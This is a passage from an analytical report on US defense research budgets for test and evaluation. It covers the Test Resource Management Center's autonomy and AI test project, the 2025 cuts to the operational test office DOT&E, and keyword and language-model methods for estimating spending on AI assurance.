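Some of the titles are misleading. "R&D in Support of DoD Enlistment, Testing and Evaluation" concerns recruits rather than weapons. The Space Test Program carries experiments into orbit. The Army's "Automatic Test Equipment Development" pays for devices that help mechanics find faults.

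The most relevant lines belong to three offices. The Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) funds test technology and oversees the test ranges. A small office advises programs on developmental testing. The independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational testing. The amounts below come from the Department of War's R-1, and the 2026 column includes reconciliation money.

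| Line | Title | Office | Fiscal 2025, $ million | Fiscal 2026, $ million | Fiscal 2027 request, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0603941D8Z | Test & Evaluation Science & Technology | TRMC | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| 0604940D8Z | Central Test and Evaluation Investment Development | TRMC | 803.8 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
| 0605100D8Z | Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | TRMC | 192.3 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
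| 0605804D8Z | Development Test and Evaluation | Developmental testing | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| 0605131D8Z | Live Fire Testing | Secretary of Defense, manager not stated | – | – | 9.0 |
| 0605118OTE | Operational Test and Evaluation | DOT&E | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| 0605131OTE | Live Fire Test and Evaluation | DOT&E | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| 0605814OTE | Operational Test Activities and Analyses | DOT&E | 102.9 | 76.5 | – |

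The total for the eight lines more than triples in two years, from $1.69 billion to $5.38 billion. Nearly all of the increase is in the first line. DOT&E's share of the total falls from 21 percent to 2 percent.

### A test line that distorts the research total

Test & Evaluation Science & Technology is in budget activity 6.3, so it counts as science and technology (S&T). It got 1.6 percent of S&T money in fiscal 2025 and would get about 15 percent under the fiscal 2027 request.

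Excluding reconciliation money, S&T rises by $3.57 billion, or 17 percent, from 2026 to the 2027 request. This test technology line accounts for $2.87 billion of that increase, and the rest of S&T rises by 3 percent. The 17 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of growing support for defense research as a whole.

The R-1 doesn't explain the growth. The best clues are in an older justification book, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023), which describes the line's ten projects for the fiscal 2024 request. The two largest, hypersonic weapons at $112.7 million and electronic warfare at $105.1 million, made up 63 percent of the request. An earlier surge came in fiscal 2023, when Congress tripled the line by adding $657.6 million, about three quarters of it for these two projects.

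Hypersonic testing needs expensive hardware. TRMC has converted Global Hawk surveillance drones into "RangeHawks," which fly along a hypersonic missile's route and record its signals. It has also built a facility that heats clean air to the temperatures an engine would meet in flight, because air heated by combustion contains fumes that give misleading results. A keyword search for "unmanned" would find the RangeHawks, but they only monitor missiles, and their autonomy is not being tested.

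Spending on hypersonic tests probably explains much of the recent growth too. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), lists more than $7.5 billion for "hypersonic weapons and test infrastructure." That sum is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it covers both weapons and ranges and must be spread over many budget lines. The R-2 for fiscal 2027 would show how much each project gained.

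Even the totals for the whole line are uncertain. Of the $1.67 billion for fiscal 2026, $713.0 million comes from the 2025 reconciliation law. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that, almost a year after the law passed, the department had committed only half of its defense money. The fiscal 2027 request contains no mandatory money, so it depends on the regular appropriations bill. Under stopgap funding, the line would receive money at a rate of about $961 million a year, a quarter of the request.

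### What the line spends on testing autonomy and AI

The relevant project is number 097, "Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test." The table gives its amounts from the 2023 exhibit. The amount for fiscal 2022 is actual, the one for 2023 includes what Congress added, the one for 2024 is a request, and those for later years are projections from March 2023.

| Fiscal year | Project 097, $ million | Whole line in the same exhibit, $ million | Project's share | Whole line in the fiscal 2027 R-1, $ million |
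|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21.0 | 463.1 | 4.5% | Not covered |
| 2023 | 99.0 | 972.4 | 10.2% | Not covered |
| 2024 | 47.4 | 345.4 | 13.7% | Not covered |
| 2025 | 41.0 | 302.1 | 13.6% | 304.6 |
| 2026 | 43.8 | 245.9 | 17.8% | 1,674.1 |
| 2027 | 44.3 | 250.2 | 17.7% | 3,834.1 |
| 2028 | 47.8 | 258.5 | 18.5% | Not covered |

From fiscal 2022 through 2024, the project had $167.4 million, nearly three times what Assured Autonomy had in its first three years. It is one of the largest items in the research budget that is clearly about testing AI. Its title is plain but doesn't appear in the R-1, because it is at the project level.

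The projection for the whole line was almost exactly right for 2025 but wrong by a factor of 15 for 2027, so the project's figure for 2027 is hard to use. Project 097 would receive $44 million, about 1 percent of the line, if it kept to the old plan, and about $680 million if it kept its planned share of the line. Neither is a good estimate, and the gap between them is larger than the cost of every DARPA program on AI assurance discussed so far. For fiscal 2026 and 2027, an analyst should record that the line includes AI testing and wait for the project's R-2A.

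Congress added $76.3 million of the project's $99.0 million in fiscal 2023 to start "AI hubs" and simulations of autonomous systems. The department had planned $22.7 million. The project's fiscal 2024 funding was therefore half the 2023 total but double the department's 2023 plan.

The exhibit attributes the 2024 increase to "enhanced Cyber Security and IT for Artificial Intelligence Assurance," a term budget books rarely use. Elsewhere it says the money is for high-performance computers for AI testing. The two descriptions may refer to the same purchase. Testers may need computers and security, but buying them is not research on test methods.

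The project's description also uses two names for it, Unmanned Autonomous System Test (UAST) in part of the text and AAIT, an abbreviation of the current title, in the rest. UAST is probably the older name and so the better search term for earlier books.

### How the test tools work

The project's main aim is to find failures before a live test, when they are cheaper and less dangerous. One set of tools chooses the conditions to test. Suppose the truck-spotting drone's performance depends on altitude, speed, dust, the angle of the sun and the kind of camouflage. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 100,000 runs. Most would be wasted, because the drone would find every truck in clear air and none in thick dust.

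TRMC's tools use optimization algorithms to look for the boundary between success and failure. A simple version halves the search range with each test. Testers know that the drone succeeds when visibility is 1,000 meters and fails when it is zero, so they try 500 meters. If it succeeds, the boundary lies below 500, and they try 250. After ten tests, the remaining range is about one meter wide (1,000 / 2¹⁰). Real conditions interact and results vary by chance, so a real search takes more runs, but still far fewer than 100,000.

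The savings have a drawback, because tests chosen for being near the edge do not give an estimate of how often the drone will fail in service. A drone that fails half of these tests might fail on one ordinary flight in a hundred. A random sample of flights does give that estimate, with the kind of statistical guarantee described for DARPA's AIQ program. A good test plan therefore needs both kinds of test, and the report should keep their results separate.

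A second tool makes a copy of the autonomy software. Engineers train a model to imitate how the original behaves, then run many copies at once, faster than real time. This produces far more data, but the data are about the copy. If the copy and the original have the same outcome in all but a fraction *ε* of runs, their failure rates can differ by as much as *ε*:

|*p*(copy) − *p*(original)| ≤ *ε*.

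A copy that matches the drone in 99 percent of runs leaves an uncertainty of up to one failure in 100. That is far too large to show that the drone meets a requirement of no more than one crash in 10,000 flights. The copy is more useful for finding suspicious situations, which testers can repeat with the real software.

The project has also automated *fault trees*, which engineers have usually drawn by hand. These diagrams work backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, the drone might hit a building only if its camera software misses the building and its range sensor also fails. If the first failure happens once in 100 approaches, the second happens once in 1,000, and the two are independent, both happen together once in 100,000 approaches. But dust can blind the camera and the range sensor at the same time, which makes the real risk much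 higher. A fault tree's accuracy therefore depends on how well it accounts for such shared causes. Software may find more of them than a tired engineer does, but only if the design data contain them.

Another tool looks for images in which a vision system is *brittle*, meaning it identifies an object in one frame and loses it in the next. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, testers can use these images for focused tests, and developers can use them to retrain the system. Testers and developers shouldn't use the same images, for the reason the CDAO's staff give for saving spare data.

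The last tool is for systems that keep learning in the field. It is supposed to warn testers when a system has changed so much that earlier test results no longer apply. It can also help judge whether software trained in a city is valid for use in a desert. This is close to "continual assurance", a goal of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, but it falls under a different office and budget activity and is described in different words, so a search for DARPA's term would not find it.

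TRMC's plans for 2023 and 2024 added synthetic training images, automatic data collection during live tests, and measures of how much people trust an autonomous system. The plans also included ways to measure defenses against drones, which need not involve AI.

The exhibit gives little evidence of how well the tools work. It describes the fault-tree software as more thorough than any person could be, but doesn't compare its output with a tree drawn by hand. It doesn't state how many defects the tools found or whether a program changed its design as a result. The exhibit does quantify the benefit of simulating torpedo tests, which it says saved over $150 million by reducing the number of runs in the water. Project 097 has only one program entry, so its cost can't be broken down by tool.

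### Tests of AI and tests that use AI

Other projects in the line often mention AI but mostly use it as a tool. Project 096, on command-and-control systems, has software that sorts through test data. One product lets Army artillery testers check their data at the end of each day. The checks used to take several days, and the testers sometimes had to repeat a test because nobody had noticed an error in time. Project 098, on cyberspace, uses AI to generate realistic network traffic.

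These projects had fiscal 2024 requests of $13.2 million and $14.7 million. Adding them to project 097 would raise the total by 59 percent, and most of the added money would be for using AI to test radios, networks and weapons. However, project 096 also includes planned work on ways to assess command systems that contain AI. That work is AI testing by any definition, so excluding the project would leave some AI testing out of the total, and the exhibit gives no separate amount for it.

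Project 096, which covers data analysis for test ranges, mentions "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)," a term that usually means AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The term appears in a list of sources of large data sets, between "Big Data" and machine learning, so a search of the budget for AGI research would turn up this project.

### The central investment and developmental test lines

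The Central Test and Evaluation Investment line, usually known as CTEIP, funds the work of turning test technology that has worked in a research project into equipment or software for the ranges. Its budget activity is 6.6, so a search limited to S&T would find the original research but not this later development.

At least two CTEIP projects began with the tools from project 097. The Navy leads Autonomy, Integration, and Teaming, which planned a demonstration on software that steers the Triton surveillance drone away from other aircraft. The Army leads the Autonomous Systems Test Capability. Both projects took over the methods for choosing test conditions and for finding defects deep in a drone's software. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes these links but gives no dollar amounts for either project. CTEIP's $1.15 billion request for fiscal 2027 therefore includes an unknown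 amount of AI testing, as Alpha-1 does.

The developmental test line has stayed between $35 million and $37 million in all three years. A line of this size can pay for advisers and for guidance such as the 2025 guidebook on AI, but not for many large tests. Because the total barely changes, a reader would have to compare the R-2A descriptions from year to year to see whether the developmental testing office has shifted its attention toward AI.

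### Who pays to test a particular weapon

All of this money is for testing in general. The Army usually pays for testing a particular system, such as a new drone, from that system's own budget line.

For the truck-spotting drone, TRMC's research line might pay for an algorithm that chooses difficult test conditions, and CTEIP might pay to build the algorithm into a simulator that several ranges can use. The drone's program pays for fuel, target trucks, engineers and analysis of its flights. The range normally charges the program only for the direct costs of the test, and the service that operates the range covers overhead from other budget lines. If the drone is important enough to be under DOT&E's oversight, DOT&E pays for its own staff and experts to review the test plan and results.

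A useful way to classify a cost is by whether the next program can use what it pays for. A method for finding the limits of a recognizer's performance will work on other recognizers, but a report that one drone found 94 percent of trucks will not help anyone test a boat. Some cases are mixed, such as a simulator that one program builds for itself and later shares, and an analyst has to choose a rule for them and state it.

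Missile defense is unusual because the titles of its budget lines identify tests of a particular weapon system. The fiscal 2027 R-1 has four lines for testing parts of the missile defense system, with requests totaling $1.23 billion. If a total for "test" lines included them, it would mostly reflect things like interceptor flights and wouldn't show how much AI was involved.

Most weapons have the opposite problem, because their lines don't have "test" in the title. The most important example is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with its $54.6 billion request. If it spent 1 percent of that on testing, it would spend $546 million, twelve times what TRMC once planned for project 097 in the same year. This is only an illustration, since nearly all of the request depends on a reconciliation law, but it shows why the test offices' lines can't measure how much the department spends on testing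 AI.

For many development programs, the justification books include an R-3, an exhibit that divides a project's costs among product development, support, test and evaluation, and management. An analyst could take the testing costs of selected autonomous systems from their R-3s. The exhibit would not separate tests of a drone's recognizer from tests of its engine, so these costs would be an upper limit on the program's own spending on AI tests. They would exclude tests that others fund.

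### DOT&E's separate appropriation

DOT&E has its own account, "Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense." A spreadsheet limited to the defense-wide account will omit the office, and so will a search for lines ending in D8Z. The office's three lines in the R-1 are on a separate page after the defense-wide total.

DOT&E had $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026. The fiscal 2027 request is $112.4 million, a drop of two thirds in a year. The cut is uneven:

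- Live-fire testing loses $97.1 million and keeps $11.0 million. In these tests, crews fire real munitions at American vehicles and aircraft to see how well they survive, and at realistic targets to see what American weapons do.
- Operational Test Activities and Analyses loses all of its $76.5 million.
- The main line, Operational Test and Evaluation, loses $50.2 million, or a third.

The main line is the one most closely connected with AI, because it supports the office's oversight of operational tests. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that oversight of AI testing was cut by two thirds. Still, the fiscal 2027 request for this line is $101.4 million, well below the $137.8 million that the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2024) projected.

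Some of the work may have moved. The R-1 has a new line for live-fire testing, 0605131D8Z, with $9.0 million in 2027. Its number matches DOT&E's live-fire line except for the suffix, which suggests a transfer into the defense-wide account. Another new line, "Weaponeering Code Sustainment," has $23.1 million. Weaponeering software estimates how many munitions it takes to destroy a target, and DOT&E's live-fire money has traditionally supported such work. If both lines are transfers, live-fire testing and its related software would have $43.1 million, 60 percent less than in 2026.

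TRMC may have taken over other tasks, but its budget totals can't confirm this. Even if all the money DOT&E lost had gone to Test & Evaluation Science & Technology, that money would account for only a tenth of the line's increase in the 2027 request.

For the previous year, the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* lists a request of $318.1 million in ordinary funding for DOT&E, plus $98.0 million from reconciliation. Congress, which controls the ordinary funding line by line, provided $336.1 million, $18.0 million more than the ordinary request. But the department's later spending plan gave the office none of the reconciliation money, so DOT&E ended up with $80.0 million less than the total request.

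### What DOT&E has done about AI

DOT&E's work on AI has mostly been policy. It held a workshop on the subject in August 2023. In December 2024 the department issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, one of a group of new manuals under DOT&E's authority. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for test infrastructure, policies and staff that can keep up with new technology, including autonomy, AI, hypersonics, directed energy, software, quantum technology and cyber. Guidance costs little compared with a test range, so the office's influence on AI testing could be large even if its AI spending is small.

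AI poses a practical problem for the office because operational testing is designed to inform the decision to start full production. By law, a major weapon normally must complete operational testing before it can go beyond a small initial production run. This works well for a tank that stays much the same for years. But if the drone's developers retrain its recognizer every month, a test that takes a year to plan, fly and report will describe a model that the troops no longer use. Testing every version in the field would be impossible, so someone has to decide which changes need a new operational test and which need only a check on saved images. An independent office has less reason than the developer to choose the cheaper option.

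### The 2025 reorganization

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at DOT&E in a memo dated May 27, 2025. The office had 94 government staff and about 80 contractors. The memo limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

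The argument about redundancy has some merit. The services have their own operational test agencies, which plan and carry out most of the tests. DOT&E approves the plans, observes the tests and writes a separate assessment. If the two usually agree, the second review delays a weapon without changing the result. Speed also matters more for drones and software than for ships, since an enemy may adapt to them within months.

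The argument against the cuts is that DOT&E is more independent than the service test agencies. A service test agency reports to the leaders of the service that wants the weapon, while DOT&E's director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress. A second review is valuable in the few cases where the first is wrong, so frequent agreement between the two isn't good evidence that the second is useless.

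*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports the department's view that the cuts will reduce costs and critics' warning that they could lead to expensive mistakes. The fiscal 2027 request for DOT&E is $223.8 million lower than its 2026 budget. That reduction equals about 0.03 percent of the $756.8 billion the department wants for research and procurement in fiscal 2027. If DOT&E's lost work would have prevented that much waste, the cut saves nothing. This assumes that no other office would catch the same problems, which is the main point in dispute.

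GAO has since provided some evidence for the critics. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports GAO's finding that staff reductions meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls related to effectiveness, suitability, [and] survivability." A smaller test office is less likely to record the flaws a weapon already has. This matters for AI because its failures often depend on unusual conditions, and recording those conditions is much of the purpose of a test.

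The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, as Terrill wrote in August 2026. Budget books show what the department plans to pay for, but DOT&E's reports were one of the few regular public sources on how particular systems had performed. Without them, an analyst who finds funding for an AI test is less likely to find the result.

### Congress's response

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain the cuts, according to *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025). The committee described an "increasing need for independent operational test and evaluation," especially in cyber and electromagnetic warfare. The extra $18.0 million for fiscal 2026 is consistent with that concern.

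The effect of the fiscal 2027 bills on DOT&E is harder to determine. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) found that three of the four defense committees had proposed between $687.2 million and $2.2 billion more in discretionary RDT&E money than the department requested. Any of these increases could restore DOT&E's budget several times over or leave it unchanged. The fourth committee's draft, from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), is dated November 15. Because DOT&E has its own appropriation, each spending bill gives the office's total in a separate paragraph, so readers can check it without searching the line-item tables.

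The annual defense authorization bill sets policy and recommends amounts, but doesn't provide the money. The House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, which suggests that lawmakers want to set part of the office's structure in law. Another section covers a repository and regional test hubs for TRMC, and a third would require test corridors for small drones. Together, these sections seem to add more to the department's testing capacity than to independent review of the results.

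One section of the Senate's version of the authorization bill, as listed by Bill Sponsor, would limit funds for TRMC's containerized test instruments until the department reports on a common design for instruments on unmanned vessels. The CDAO's JATIC has a similar aim for tests of AI models. Congress had not passed the bill by early September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

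S. 4784, another bill before the Senate, proposes a more fundamental change. If the department sets up a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, its commander would become the main operational test authority for those systems and could buy limited numbers of them for testing, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A specialized tester would understand autonomy better than a general one. But if the commander is also responsible for getting the systems into use, the arrangement would weaken the separation between buyer and tester that DOT&E was created to protect.

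## Counting by keyword: the 2020 study of autonomy and AI in the defense budget

An analyst who follows one office at a time will miss AI work in offices they didn't think to check. Searching the whole research budget for a fixed set of words avoids that problem but creates others. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, ran such a search for *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*.

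The 2020 study searched the science and technology (S&T) parts of the fiscal 2020 justification books for the Army, the Navy and Marine Corps, the Air Force, and DARPA. It compared the descriptions at each level of the budget with a list of about a hundred AI terms and a shorter list of autonomy terms. The smallest budget items are program entries, which the study calls components.

| Level | In the books | Autonomy matches | AI matches | Matches for both |
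|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program elements | 143 | 44 | 13 | 9 |
| Projects | 674 | 201 | 62 | 36 |
| Program entries | 2,312 | 789 | 287 | 198 |

The AI terms came from an earlier CSET project that identified AI research among scientific papers, so they include phrases that budget writers seldom use, such as "average link clustering." The autonomy terms include words that are very common in budget documents, such as "algorithm," "automatic" and "predictive." These words could match entries about a better sonar filter or a maintenance schedule, which may be why a third of all program entries counted as autonomy-related.

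The researchers found that 69 percent of the AI entries also matched a keyword on the autonomy list. They inferred that much of the military's AI research serves drones and other unmanned systems, and that purely digital uses such as cyber defense get less. But the AI list includes "autonomous system," "autonomous vehicle" and "autonomous navigation," and the autonomy list includes "autonomous." Any entry that matched one of those AI terms counted as both, so the lists themselves produced some of the overlap.

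### Three estimates of the same spending

Konaev and colleagues turned the matches into dollars in three ways:

- The *component-level* estimate adds up the amounts for the program entries that matched.
- The *program-element* estimate adds up the full budgets of the program elements that matched.
- The *maximum* estimate starts with the full budgets of the matching program elements. It then adds matching projects from the other program elements, and matching entries from the other projects.

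The table gives their AI estimates for fiscal 2018 through 2020 combined.

| Organization | AI entries | Component-level, $ million | Program-element, $ million | Maximum, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 155 | 1,194 | 896 | 2,227 |
| Navy | 49 | 2,465 | 1,417 | 3,655 |
| Air Force | 33 | 642 | 481 | 1,482 |
| DARPA | 50 | 1,586 | 3,110 | 4,200 |
| Total | 287 | 5,887 | 5,904 | 11,564 |

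The component-level and program-element totals differ by only $17 million because differences between organizations happen to offset each other. The component-level figure is higher for all three military departments, while the program-element figure is almost twice as high for DARPA. The two methods differ even more for advanced technology development, at $1,281 million and $201 million.

In the Air Force budget, for example, only one program element matched: University Research Initiatives, whose description lists AI alongside nanotechnology and sensor networks. None of the six program entries under it matched. The Air Force's $481 million program-element estimate therefore comes entirely from a line where the component-level search found no AI entry, while its $642 million component-level estimate comes entirely from lines that the program-element method excluded.

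The three matching program elements in basic research were the Air Force line and the Defense Research Sciences lines of DARPA and the Navy. Their budgets for the three years total $3.16 billion, but the matching entries account for only $1.33 billion, or 42 percent. Even $1.33 billion may be too high, because an entry that mentions machine learning once counts in full.

This is a particular problem for the Navy, which divides its budget into larger pieces. Its matching entries average $50 million over the three years, compared with less than $8 million for the Army's. A $50 million entry is more likely to combine AI with other work, so the Navy's lead in the component-level column may reflect how it writes its budget books. The component-level method also undercounts some projects, because it counts entries as zero when a project doesn't give separate amounts for them.

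The true total could be higher than the maximum estimate. The estimate can omit a matching entry that has no separate amount, and it omits any AI work whose description uses none of the listed terms.

The maximum also can't be used to show a trend. It falls 22 percent, from $4.14 billion in fiscal 2020 to $3.23 billion in 2021, while the program-element estimate rises slightly. The budget books project amounts beyond 2020 only for program elements and projects, so the maximum doesn't include individual entries after that year. Konaev and colleagues are "moderately confident" in their figures and recommend reading them as a sign of priorities rather than as exact sums.

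### What the search could not find out about assurance

Neither list has a term for assurance, verification, robustness or testing. "Adversarial" appears only in "generative adversarial network," a type of model that can produce realistic images. The search could still find assurance research whose description mentioned machine learning, but it couldn't separate that research from other AI work.

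The researchers considered searching for safety and security terms but decided against it, because words such as "robust," "resilient" and "safety" are so common in military writing that the search would have returned many false matches. They read the program descriptions instead, and gave no count or dollar amount for safety work.

From this reading, the 2020 study concluded that DARPA led the research on making AI safe and secure, and it named ten DARPA programs, including Assured Autonomy and GARD. Some of the others are debatable, and another reader might have chosen differently. For example, Learning with Less Labels appears from its title to be about training models with less labeled data.

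The 2020 study also found that the descriptions of most of the hundreds of AI and autonomy programs didn't mention safety or security features, and experts inside and outside the department largely agreed that this was a gap. But a description may be only a paragraph long, and a team building a drone may test its software thoroughly yet use the whole paragraph to describe what the drone will do.

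The same caution applies to the study's count of "trust," the only related word counted. It appears in 18 of the 789 autonomy entries (2 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI entries (4 percent). The researchers treat this as evidence that the military was neglecting the question of when people should rely on machines. But an entry about "calibrated confidence" or "explainable" recommendations would address that question and not be counted.

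The study missed more assurance work through its choice of budget books than through its choice of keywords. The Test Resource Management Center's budget line for test technology is officially S&T, but it appears in the books of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which the study didn't cover. The study also left out budget activities 4 to 8, which include operational testing, test ranges and most of the CDAO's money. It is therefore a poor source for any claim about how much the department spends on testing AI.

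Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, searched the same year's budget with fewer keywords but included budget activities 4 to 7. According to Konaev and colleagues, it found 222 AI-related activities, fewer than CSET's 287 even though it covered more stages of work. The number of matches therefore depends heavily on the word list.

The list is also out of date, with no entry for "language model," "foundation model" or "generative AI." The printed version also lacks the abbreviations "AI" and "ML," so the search could miss a description that never spells them out.

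### Bounds for a $300 million program element

The errors can be large. Suppose a program element has a budget of $300 million, and an analyst searches its entries for "robustness," "verification" and "assurance."

| Program entry | Matching words | Amount, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Defending image recognizers against deception | "Adversarial robustness" | 12 |
| Safety proofs for self-driving trucks | "Verification" | 18 |
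| Drone software, including monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions | "Assurance" | Not stated |
| Encryption for field radios | "Information assurance" | 30 |
| Backup power for bases | "Mission assurance" | 20 |
| All other entries | None | 180 |

The stated amounts add up to $260 million, so the drone entry can have at most $40 million. The matches total $80 million if the analyst treats the missing amount as zero, and $120 million if the drone entry gets the whole $40 million.

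Both figures include two false matches. "Information assurance" is computer security, and "mission assurance" means keeping bases and equipment working during an attack or a disaster. Without those entries, the lower bound *L* and the upper bound *U* are:

*L* = 12 + 18 = $30 million

*U* = *L* + (300 − 260) = $70 million

The simple total of $80 million is higher than the upper bound, even though it counts the drone entry as zero. Two false matches added $50 million, which is more than the omitted drone amount could be.

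These bounds assume that someone has read the other entries and found nothing relevant. If nobody has, some of their $180 million could be assurance work described in different words, and the upper bound rises to $250 million. Searching only the program element's overview would give either $300 million or nothing, depending on whether the overview contains one of the keywords.

False matches from a keyword search can be just as large in real budgets. In the Department of War's R-1, five program elements with "assured," "assurance" or "robust" in their titles had a combined $1.09 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with $8.9 million for the CDAO's Responsible AI line. The five cover trustworthy microchips ($934 million in two lines), cyber infrastructure, satellite navigation for the Army, and a risk management system.

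### The Army's AI lines and the danger of titles

Titles are the quickest text to search because they are all in the R-1. The Army's three AI lines show why they aren't enough.

| Line | Title | Fiscal 2025, $ million | Fiscal 2026, $ million | Fiscal 2027 request, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0601601A | Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research | 9.9 | 17.0 | – |
| 0602180A | Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies | 17.1 | 13.7 | – |
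| 0603040A | Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies | 25.0 | 37.5 | – |
| | **Total** | **52.0** | **68.2** | **–** |

Titles alone are not enough to conclude that the Army's AI research grew by 31 percent in 2026 or ended in 2027, although a title search would suggest both. Part of the growth came from Congress rather than the Army. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research* lists a fiscal 2026 request of $7.0 million for the basic research line, and Congress provided $17.0 million.

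The end is harder to interpret because the work may have been cancelled or moved. Cancellation is plausible because the Army's whole S&T budget falls by 30 percent in the fiscal 2027 request, counting last year's reconciliation money. If the work moved, it may now be in lines named after weapons or missions. The combat vehicle technology line would be a natural place, although its own budget falls from $169.3 million to $70.5 million.

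The Army has placed AI research inside other program elements before. According to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, the applied research line had no money until fiscal 2022, yet Konaev and colleagues found 155 AI entries in the Army's fiscal 2020 budget books. One Army project, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology," was inside the program element for combat vehicles. A chart based on the applied line's title would show this research starting in 2022 and stopping in 2026, and at least the start date would be wrong.

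Short search terms cause the opposite error. A title search for the letters "AI" also finds "Acquisition Integration and Interoperability (AI2)," a line with a fiscal 2027 request of $668.6 million. An analyst who didn't notice would replace the Army's $68.2 million with a sum almost ten times as large and wrongly report a large increase. A search that ignores capitalization also finds DARPA's "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics," because "maintaining" and "chain" contain the letters "ai," although that line probably does fund much of DARPA's applied AI research.

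### A better procedure

A count of AI assurance work should search program entries and combine the search with careful reading:

1. **Use two lists of terms, and require a match from each.** The first list identifies AI, with "AI" and "ML" as whole words and newer terms such as "language model." The second identifies assurance. It could start with the features that Konaev and colleagues looked for in their reading, such as reliability, traceability and explainability, then add "verification," "red team" and "test and evaluation." Current policy documents suggest more terms. Deltek's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes White House research priorities that include "adversarial robustness" and the "interpretability, controllability and steerability" of AI systems.
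2. **Exclude phrases, not entries.** The search should ignore "information assurance," "mission assurance" and "quality assurance" wherever they occur. Dropping every entry that contains one of them would also lose an entry on encryption that includes a real AI assurance task.
3. **Test the search on known cases.** It should find Assured Autonomy, GARD, and the Test Resource Management Center's project on testing autonomy and AI. If it misses one, the lists need work.
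4. **Have two people read every match separately.** They should decide whether each entry is about AI assurance before they see each other's answers, then discuss the disagreements and record how they settled them.
5. **Apply a fixed share rule to mixed entries.** If one of an entry's five planned tasks is assurance, the analyst might count a fifth of its budget as the central estimate, with zero and the full amount as the bounds.
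6. **Read a random sample of the entries that didn't match.** This is the only step that shows how much the search missed.
7. **Publish the list of entries.** Each row should include the budget book, the program element, the amount, the sentence that justified the decision, and both readers' answers.

The fourth step needs a measure of agreement that accounts for chance. Suppose two people read 200 matches and each accept 40. They both accept 30, both reject 150, and disagree on 20, so they agree 90 percent of the time. Two people who each accepted a fifth of the matches at random would agree 68 percent of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). *Cohen's kappa*, a common statistic, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Many researchers would accept that figure, but it suggests that the definition of assurance is still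 somewhat unclear.

For the sixth step, suppose the readers check 200 of 2,000 unmatched entries and find no assurance work. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 200 with 95 percent confidence, so the search may have missed up to 30 entries. If each had $10 million, the total could be $300 million too low.

The share rule is the most arbitrary step. DARPA's Accelerating Artificial Intelligence program had a single amount of $24.1 million for robustness and two other subjects. An equal split would assign $8.0 million to robustness, but DARPA may have planned to spend much more or much less.

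Publishing the list matters because readers will disagree about such cases. The CSET report gives its keywords and counts but doesn't list the 287 entries, so a reader who would exclude image processing, for example, can't recalculate the total.

### Language models as readers

Language models can now do much of the reading. An early attempt came from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a Pentagon-funded university partnership. For *DoD Budget Justification Book Keyword Search Association*, Buettner, Gorman and colleagues (2024) searched the fiscal 2024 books for "JADC2," the command-and-control effort, and extracted the sentences around each match. They also used ChatGPT to find related acronyms and summarize sections of the books.

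They describe the work as rudimentary and meant only as a proof of concept. Extracting and summarizing text is also easier than deciding whether an entry is mainly about a subject, so the demonstration doesn't show how accurately a model would classify the budget.

The researchers' practical findings are more useful. Some books had tables as images, which the researchers had to convert with character recognition software that sometimes misreads text. One misread decimal point can turn a $12.0 million program into a $120 million one. They recommended that the services stop using images of tables and publish the data in a structured format such as XML. They say the books are available only as PDFs, but the electronic version of DARPA's fiscal 2019 book includes an XML file.

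Anyone who uses a model to classify entries has to measure its errors, and a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 60 of 2,300 entries are about AI assurance. A model finds 54 of them, or 90 percent, and wrongly flags 45 of the others, or 2 percent. It has classified almost 98 percent of all entries correctly, yet nearly half of the 99 it flagged are not about AI assurance.

*Recall* is the share of true cases the model finds (here 90 percent), and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true (here 55 percent). Low precision is easy to fix because two people can read 99 entries in a day or two. Low recall is worse because nobody sees the entries the model missed. The model should therefore be instructed to flag doubtful cases and leave exclusions to the human readers.

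To estimate recall, the readers need a sample of entries that they classified before seeing the model's answers. A random sample of 200 would contain only about five true cases, too few for a good estimate, so they should add entries from projects where assurance work is likely and allow for this in the calculation. They should also record the model's version and instructions, since a newer model may classify the same text differently.

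### Why the totals for defense AI disagree

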